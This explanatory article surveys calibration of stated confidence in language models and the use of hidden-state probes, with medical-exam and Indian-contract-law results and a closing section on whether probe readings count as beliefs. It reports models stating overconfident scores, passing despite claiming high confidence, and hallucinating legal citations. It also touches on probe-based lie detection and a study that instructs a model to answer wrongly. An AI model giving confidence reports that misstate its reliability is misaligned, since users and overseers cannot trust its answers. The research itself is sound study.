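# Probing language models for calibrated confidence in medical and legal advice

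## Stated confidence, calibration and probes

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People ask these models medical and legal questions, and a wrong answer reads much like a right one. A model can also say how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". Researchers call this its stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Stated confidence is often not calibrated.

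One possible remedy is to use a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading a question and writing an answer, instead of its text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers how likely the answer is to be correct. Whether this estimate is a better guide than the model's own words depends on what the probe learned to predict and how researchers score it, and studies differ on both.

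### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer two kinds of component read the current list and add something to it. Attention heads bring in information from the same position in the text and from earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. In symbols:

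h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h is the hidden state, or activation, of one token at one layer. Every component reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of confidence methods, that this stream is the only channel between layers and positions in standard designs. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

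*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which makes about 131,000 numbers per token. A probe usually reads only one layer at one token. That is very often the last token, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

A model's final hidden state determines its token probabilities, but different hidden states can produce the same probabilities, so information is lost before the model produces text. A probe of the final hidden state therefore has access to at least as much information as a method that sees only the output. The extra information may not help predict whether an answer is correct.

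### Four sources of a confidence number

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin, and the model answers no. At least four numbers could go with that answer.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Anyone who can query the model can do this, and for closed commercial models there may be little else available. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence on open models but had only stated confidence from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stated confidence is also the number users act on, since they see only the model's text. Its weakness is that the values tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per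 question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered near the top.

Output probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question this can be the probability of a single letter, while for a longer answer it is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, usually adjusted for length. Only some providers reveal token probabilities. The measure also mixes doubt about the advice with doubt about the wording. The model may divide probability among "No", "It isn't safe" and "Avoid the combination", although all three give the patient the same advice.

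Consistency avoids that problem by comparing meanings. If a model is asked the same question ten times and nine of its answers are no, the consistency is 0.9. This needs no special access, only the money for ten answers and some way to judge whether two answers agree. Judging agreement is easy for yes-or-no answers but hard for a page of legal advice. Models can also be consistently wrong. Liang and colleagues show a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed and were all mistaken.

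Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, which means either the model's weights must be public or the company that runs it must cooperate. A patient or client who uses a closed service cannot run a probe, but the provider can. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that running a probe takes less compute than generating one token, whereas measuring consistency takes more compute than answering the question.

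Good calibration in one of these signals does not guarantee good calibration in the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which signal was tested.

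### Scoring a confidence number

For each answer, all the usual measures take a confidence p between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

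ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Someone who always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, which makes a handy reference point.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

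A model's stated confidence can differ widely from a probe's scores for the same answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and states 95% confidence in each. A probe gives 0.8 to five of the answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 95% on all | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
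| Probe, 0.8 on five and 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | about 0.71 |
| Constant 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Probe readings cut in half | 0.30 | 0.30 | about 0.71 |

All ten stated confidences are 0.95, so they fall into one bin. The accuracy is 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.35. Each of the six right answers adds 0.05² to the Brier sum and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.95², for a total of 3.625, or 0.3625 per answer. This is a worse score than stating 50% every time would give. Because the stated confidences are equal, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

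The probe's readings for its two groups match their success rates exactly, four in five and two in five, so its ECE is zero. The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher reading in 12 pairs, the readings tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher reading in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 17 out of 24.

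A constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to distrust, because calibration alone does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The halved probe sorts the answers exactly as well as the original, but its confidence values are far too low. The Brier score responds to both faults, which is why the original probe scores better than the constant, 0.20 against 0.24, although both have an ECE of zero.

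Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a bad probe swapped the two values, giving 0.4 to the group with four right answers and 0.8 to the group with two. With two bins, its ECE is 0.4. With all ten answers in a single bin, its ECE is zero, because the average confidence is still 0.6, which equals the share of right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that authors rarely justify their choice of bins.

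Liang and colleagues found that 81 of 146 papers testing a confidence method against correctness reported only ranking measures such as AUROC. These measures don't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Bad calibration with good ranking is fairly easy to repair. Recalibration takes a set of answers with known outcomes and learns a new scale for the old scores. Platt scaling, a common method, replaces a score s with

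p = sigmoid(a·s + c), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and chooses the two numbers a and c to fit the known outcomes. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase in place of the smooth curve; it can turn neighbouring scores into ties but never reverses them. Either method could bring the halved probe back to 0.8 and 0.4. Neither can do much for the model that states 95% every time. With a single input value, the best available move is to map 95% to 60%, and that gives the constant in the third row of the table.

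### The linear probe

Most of the probes in this literature are linear. Such a probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

A linear probe is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. For example, with a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) and bias b = −0.2, the sum is 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the probe's output is sigmoid(1.4), or about 0.80. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the higher the output.

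To train the probe, a researcher collects questions with known answers, lets the model respond, marks each response right or wrong, and stores the hidden state at the chosen layer and token. The language model itself stays fixed. Only w and b change, and a computer adjusts them to make the following quantity small:

average of −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + α·(sum of squared weights)

The bracketed expression heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, and the researcher tunes its strength α on a development set of examples outside the training data. The method can be applied to labels other than correctness. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses it with a label for whether a sentence is grammatical.

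A probe must be tested on data it was not trained on. Kale had 1,800 examples per subject area and used 60% of them for training. A hidden state usually holds several thousand numbers, so a linear probe has more weights than training examples and can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Good performance on the training set is therefore no evidence that the probe works. The layer must also be chosen without using the test set. Someone who tries 32 layers and reports the best test result has in effect trained on the test set. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what models retain from their training data, follows the standard practice of picking the layer by AUROC on a development set.

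Even with a sound test set, a probe may be picking up something trivial, such as question length, if longer questions are harder. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests for this on programming tasks. Its probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. Over 50 random splits into training and test tasks, the probe's average AUROC was 0.881. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.657, so length carried some of the signal but far from all of it. A text baseline, which uses all the words but none of the hidden states, is harder for a probe to beat.

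In Kale's tests on five open models, with readings taken after the answer, the best layer's probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. Its AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively. The ECE figures deserve less weight because the probe was trained on hundreds of marked answers and the stated confidence on none. Simple recalibration might therefore have produced much of the drop in ECE, but it could not have produced the rise in AUROC. Kale also tried non-linear probes but kept the linear ones because they performed best.

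### What the probe is trained to predict

Two probes with the same formula can answer different questions, depending on the labels.

One possible label is whether a particular answer is correct. Each response gets a single mark, and the probe takes as input the hidden state after the model has generated the response. Yang and colleagues use the term "response calibration" for agreement with this label.

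Another label is how often the model answers a given question correctly. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 100 responses per question and used the share of correct ones as the target, which they call capability calibration. A probe for this target can use the question alone, before the model answers. Among trivia questions that the model got wrong in a single response, they found success rates anywhere from 0 to 1.

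Take a question that a model gets right seven times in ten. The ideal question-level confidence is 0.7. The ideal confidence for one response is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who reports 0.7 every time has a question-level Brier score of zero, but measured against single responses the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap is general:

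question-level Brier = expected response-level Brier − average variance of correctness

For this question the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, which is again 0.21. The gap comes entirely from randomness in which answer the model gives, so it disappears if the model always gives the same answer. Kale's experiments are close to that case because they turned the randomness off.

The two targets have different uses in advice. A question-level estimate can help decide, before the model answers, whether a question should go to a doctor or a lawyer. A patient who already has an answer needs to know whether that answer is likely to be right, but a probe that reads only the question gives the same 0.7 to the seven right responses and the three wrong ones. To train models to state their confidence more accurately, Wang and colleagues combine the two targets by averaging the question's success rate with the individual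 response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the example, a right response would get a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35.

The question-level experiments also show that a probe does not always outperform stated confidence that has been recalibrated. Yang and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence by isotonic regression before comparing it with a probe. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stated confidence from Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.246 before recalibration and 0.166 after, while the probe scored 0.116. For gpt-oss-20b the corresponding scores were 0.120, 0.081 and 0.103, so recalibrated stated confidence did better than the probe. How much a probe adds depends on how informative the model's stated confidence already is.

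A probe can also learn whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. The label depends on the facts, so the model need not have answered anything. Such a probe can still choose answers. *LUMOS* attaches each multiple-choice option to the question, scores the four combinations and takes the highest. But a true statement may not be a correct answer. "Warfarin is a blood thinner" is true, but it does not tell the patient whether to take ibuprofen. A good score on one of the three targets also does not settle whether any of these readings should be called a belief.

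### Early history

The main ideas date from 2022 and 2023 and were tested on models that have long been surpassed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models judge their own answers. They showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the chance of answering a given question correctly, using labels from 30 sampled answers per question. They retrained the whole model along with the added output, so this was not yet a probe in the present sense. After training on trivia alone, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a word-prediction task, where its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than always predicting 0.5 would give. In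 *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the model fixed and trained a small neural network on its hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. They wrote or collected 6,084 statements on six topics and always tested on a topic absent from training. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another, compared with 54% for the same classifier on the output of BERT, an older language model. On 245 sentences that one of the models had written itself, accuracy at the best layer fell to 64% because the probe called too many of them true. It rose to 71% only after Azaria and Mitchell raised the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, using some of those same sentences to set it. The probe could therefore still partly rank the model's own sentences by truth, but its probabilities were unreliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later ran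 the same kind of probe on altered versions of its test statements and concluded that such probes rely on superficial resemblance.

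## How well models state their confidence in medical and legal answers

A check on a model's stated confidence is useful only where that confidence is unreliable. On medical exam questions, commercial models from 2024 and 2025 state confidence that differs from their accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points on average. The bigger problem is that, in the older models where researchers have measured it, stated confidence is only slightly lower, or no lower, when the answer is wrong. There is less evidence from law, partly because it is harder to say what a right legal answer is.

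### Medical exam questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams. Each model answered and explained its choice. In a second prompt, the researchers showed the model the question and its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) within each specialty and averaged the results.

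| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more by subject than by model. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was also lowest.

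Some of this error is noise. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% would still show an average gap of about 0.024 between confidence and accuracy in a sample of 100 questions, and a larger one once the answers are split into bins. The top two models may therefore be better calibrated than they appear in the table. But a model with GPT-5's accuracy could state 97% for every answer, giving no sign of which were wrong, and still have an ECE of about 0.06. Boie and colleagues give no AUROC, so this possibility can't be ruled out. They also wrongly equate an ECE of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions. A model that always states 60% and is right half the time has the same ECE but makes no confident errors.

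OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models. The newer ones may be better calibrated, but the table is weak evidence for that. GPT-5 did better than its two smaller versions, which did equally well, but Gemini 2.5 shows that a highly accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated.

The most direct medical evidence on how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones comes from *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, and recorded the output probability of the letter. Every model typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, nearly always in multiples of five. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged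 from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For the same two models, the AUROC of the output probability was 0.71 and 0.87.

Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, had the widest gap, with an AUROC of 0.58 for stated confidence and 0.84 for output probability. If a clinic accepted only answers above the best cut-off for stated confidence, it would accept 90% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones. With the best cut-off for output probability, it would accept 66% of the right answers and fewer than 10% of the wrong ones. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they tested, so both results are slightly better than they would be on new questions. Still, the output probabilities contained a good deal of information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not.

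Output probability also had a calibration problem. The best cut-offs lay between 91% and almost 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 90% was doubtful. Recalibration can correct this kind of fault.

GPT-4o's Brier scores were 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for output probability, a much smaller gap than the one between its AUROCs. Its accuracy was 89%, and assigning 89% confidence to every answer would also give a Brier score of about 0.10 (0.89 × 0.11). By this measure, GPT-4o's stated confidence was no more informative than its average exam result. Output probability was only slightly better, because the Brier score can improve only a little when a model makes few errors.

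The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are at least two years older than those of late 2026. Both signals ranked answers better in the more accurate models, and this trend may have continued. Claude and Gemini were not included because their providers did not reveal token probabilities at the time.

Single-letter answers are also the easiest case for output probability. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had models write out their answers, then matched each answer to one of four options. They tested ten open models, including Llama 3 models and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. Over whole sentences, output probability did poorly on calibration and ranking. Stated confidence was more reliable in the larger models. The best signal overall was semantic entropy, a form of consistency. To calculate it, the researchers sampled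 ten answers, grouped them by the option chosen, and measured how widely they were spread.

For the two reasoning models in the group, on the six more common specialties, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 and 0.74, and semantic entropy 0.84 and 0.86. Testoni and Calixto also tried a method that takes much less compute. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's written reasoning, then fitted a simple regression on these counts using answers already marked right or wrong. This method reached 0.79 and 0.77 from a single answer.

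Here too, results differ widely between medical specialties. Testoni and Calixto tested three OpenAI models with semantic entropy alone. For one of them, GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science, although its accuracy was 93 to 94% in both. These AUROC figures are uncertain because the model made only six or seven errors in the whole psychology set. All thirteen models are at least a generation old.

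### Disagreement between stated confidence and output probability

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options, none of them specifically medical or legal. They compared the confidence each model stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave the chosen option. Across individual questions the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, which suggests that stated confidence is not a report of output probability.

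The correlation is low largely because nearly every stated score is an 8, 9 or 10, so the scores can't follow a probability that varies from question to question. The low correlation doesn't show whether the stated score or the probability is at fault, though Bentegeac and colleagues' results point to the stated score.

Models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for the versions without that training. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models in the sample did not always do better. The correlation was 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for its successor Qwen3, whose stated scores were more tightly bunched.

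### Sensitivity to phrasing

Stated confidence also changes with text unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the task on three of the models. Average stated confidence rose from 8.43 to 8.81 after praise such as "You are a genius", to 8.61 after criticism, and to 8.65 after irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. These shifts are small, but the correlation between stated confidence and output probability fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Asking the model to make its score reflect its internal probabilities had no significant effect.

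Changing the response format has a larger effect. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on trivia and mathematics using three formats. In the first, the model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

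Under the scoring rule, a model with a chance p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A consistent model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. The Qwen models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those when given the choice. Models this small may be bad at following such rules, so the figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for GPT-5 or its successors. It does show that a model may not act on the confidence it states.

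Ghosh and colleagues also found a case where the worse signal had the better ECE. After recalibration, ECE was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement was the better guide, with a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near 28%, the overall share of correct answers.

Wording may have affected the medical results as well. Boie and colleagues asked each model to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain, so a higher number meant less uncertainty. The low expected calibration errors (ECEs) suggest that the models mostly followed the scale. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.127 with this prompt, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues, who asked for "confidence", found a calibration error below 0.10. The two groups used different exams and bins,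 so wording is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Errors in legal answers

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) is the legal study closest to these medical ones. In early 2026, the researchers gave 60 short cases on Indian contract law to three consumer products: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the search service Perplexity, and Meta AI in WhatsApp (Meta did not disclose the underlying model). GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the medical studies, but OpenAI has since replaced it too. The prompt asked for a definitive verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

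| Product | Correct verdicts | Errors stated with 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 | 4 of 7 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 9 of 14 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 19 of 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

John and colleagues define the high-confidence error rate as

HCER = (wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10) / (all cases) × 100%

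They call it a measure of risk rather than calibration. A hypothetical model that states a confidence of 9 in all 60 cases and gets 54 right is perfectly calibrated, but its six errors give it a rate of 10%, which is worse than ChatGPT's. Another hypothetical model that always states 8 and is always wrong has a rate of zero. The rate also falls whenever accuracy rises, even if the stated confidence never changes.

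For a rough calibration check, a confidence rating of 9.4 out of 10 can be treated as 94%. Average confidence then exceeded accuracy by about 6 percentage points for ChatGPT, 11 for Perplexity and 23 for Meta AI. With 60 cases, only Meta AI's gap is clearly too large to be due to chance. The prompt may have widened all three gaps by assigning the models a role equivalent to a Supreme Court judge.

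John and colleagues suspect that older judgments outweigh newer statutes in the models' training. Accuracy was lowest on ten cases about a 2018 law that made courts more willing to order a party to carry out a contract. But each product got only one fewer case right in this group than in the preceding group of ten, which was about damages, so the evidence for this explanation is slight.

Readers will take a citation in a legal draft as a claim that the case exists, even though it comes with no stated confidence level. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23%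 for a mid-2024 GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates do not include real cases cited for something they don't support.

Newer models also cite more cases per document. If errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case at the lowest hallucination rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Errors probably cluster in certain drafts, which would lower both figures. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and past rates are too uneven to reliably predict those of its successors.

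### What counts as a correct answer

In Testoni and Calixto's tests, all thirteen models scored between 27% and 35% on speech-language pathology exam questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored at least 87% in every other specialty. Speech-language pathology may be unusually hard for models, or the exam's answer key may contain errors.

Contested legal questions may have no answer key. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which a judge had dissented. They had a model summarize each case, with changed names and equally strong arguments for both sides. They then asked three other models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and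 Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. All three models date from 2024 and are at least two generations old.

Claude 3.5 was the most consistent model, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time. Its average consistency must have been at least 94.7%, so if consistency is read as confidence that the court would agree, it was too high by about 42 points. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. In each pair, the model had weighed the same arguments differently, much as the judges had.

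A confidence figure for legal advice depends on which claim it refers to. A model could reasonably be 95% sure that an argument is sound but 55% sure that a court would accept it. If comparable panels of judges would rule for one party six times in ten, the best possible forecast is 60%. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A poor score on such questions may therefore reflect unsettled law more than any fault in the model.

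Sometimes the correct answer is that the law is unsettled. One of John and colleagues' cases depended on whether the 2018 law applied to earlier contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, but the court recalled that judgment in late 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled, with a confidence of 10. A model that called it unsettled with the same confidence would have been right, though the prompt's instruction to give a definitive verdict discouraged that answer.

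Long answers are also harder to assess. If a page of advice makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Even if every claim is true, the page may leave out a filing deadline that decides the case. Someone has to judge how much such an omission matters before marking the page right or wrong, and lawyers may disagree.

Narrower questions, such as whether a cited case exists or supports the point made, are easier to label. Liu and colleagues planted errors in passages from real court briefs. A second expert reviewed 40 of the labels for misrepresented cases and agreed with the first reviewer on 95% of them. But without a paid database, it can be hard to establish even that a case exists. A lookup in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, did not find 132 of the genuine citations in their test set, and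 GPT-5, working as a citation checker, wrongly flagged a quarter of those.

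## When a probe reading counts as a belief

A language model is given a patient's notes, and a probe on its hidden states returns 0.8 for the statement "this patient has pneumonia". This could mean that the model is 80% sure of the diagnosis, or only that a researcher has found a way to predict pneumonia from numbers inside the model. If the model then writes that the patient's lungs are clear, it has failed to report what it believes in the first case, but in the second it may not have a belief about the diagnosis.

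### Four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree. The better a reading meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

Accuracy means the reading tracks the truth on questions whose answers the model ought to know. For pneumonia, a researcher could collect clear cases with confirmed diagnoses and compute the Brier score of the readings. The model may still hold false beliefs about hard cases. But if its beliefs were mostly false even on easy cases, those beliefs could not help explain why it performs well.

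Coherence means that the readings are consistent with each other. The readings for "this patient has pneumonia" and "this patient does not have pneumonia" should add up to about 1. "Pneumonia and a fever" should not get a higher reading than "pneumonia" alone, and rewording a statement should not change its reading.

Uniformity means that the same probe, with the same weights, also works for fractures and kidney disease. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly for practical reasons. A model might track the truth differently in each specialty, but researchers would then need a new set of labelled cases for each one.

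Use means that the information affects what the model writes. To test this, a researcher can alter the hidden state so that the reading drops from 0.8 to 0.2, then check whether the model stops recommending antibiotics. The result can be hard to interpret because the output depends on more than one belief. For example, the patient may need antibiotics for another infection.

### Accuracy without belief

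None of the four is enough by itself. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements with known answers, and among those statements truth coincides with many other properties. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists several, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A medical probe that had learned to detect agreement with textbooks would do well on exam questions but fail where textbooks are out of date.

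They also found a simpler failure, on negated statements. They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and the probes classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%. Adding the original statements and some negated sentences on another topic to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60%.

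Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute this failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard, and AUROC does not show whether the readings for a statement and its negation add up to 1.

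A probe can also accurately read information that the model does not use. A hidden state may contain information from earlier processing that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls "leftover". In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick one value out of about 50. In trials where it picked the wrong one, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time. Similarly, a model could write the wrong diagnosis while its hidden state contained enough information to identify the right one.

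In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and split its hidden states into about 16,000 component features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared on both lists. On statements not used in the ranking, removing features that appeared on both lists changed 12.2% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the answer, though the gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is modest.

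An effect on the answer is not enough to establish a belief either. In one run, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Removing features that merely made the model more likely to output the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Uniformity across specialties is also insufficient, because a probe could detect textbook style equally well in all of them.

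### Searching for belief by coherence alone

A probe trained on labels learns whatever predicts the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels at all. In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and collects the hidden states for both. Subtracting the average of each group is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. The probe then gives a reading p₁ to the "Yes" version and p₂ to the "No" version, and training minimizes the average of

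loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term of the loss penalizes readings that do not add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the two readings for pneumonia are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The formula does not use the correct diagnosis, but Burns and colleagues still expected the method to find truth because they thought few other features in a model would satisfy these constraints.

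CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt gave the most suggestive result. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states evidently still contained the information needed for the right answers when the model's output got worse.

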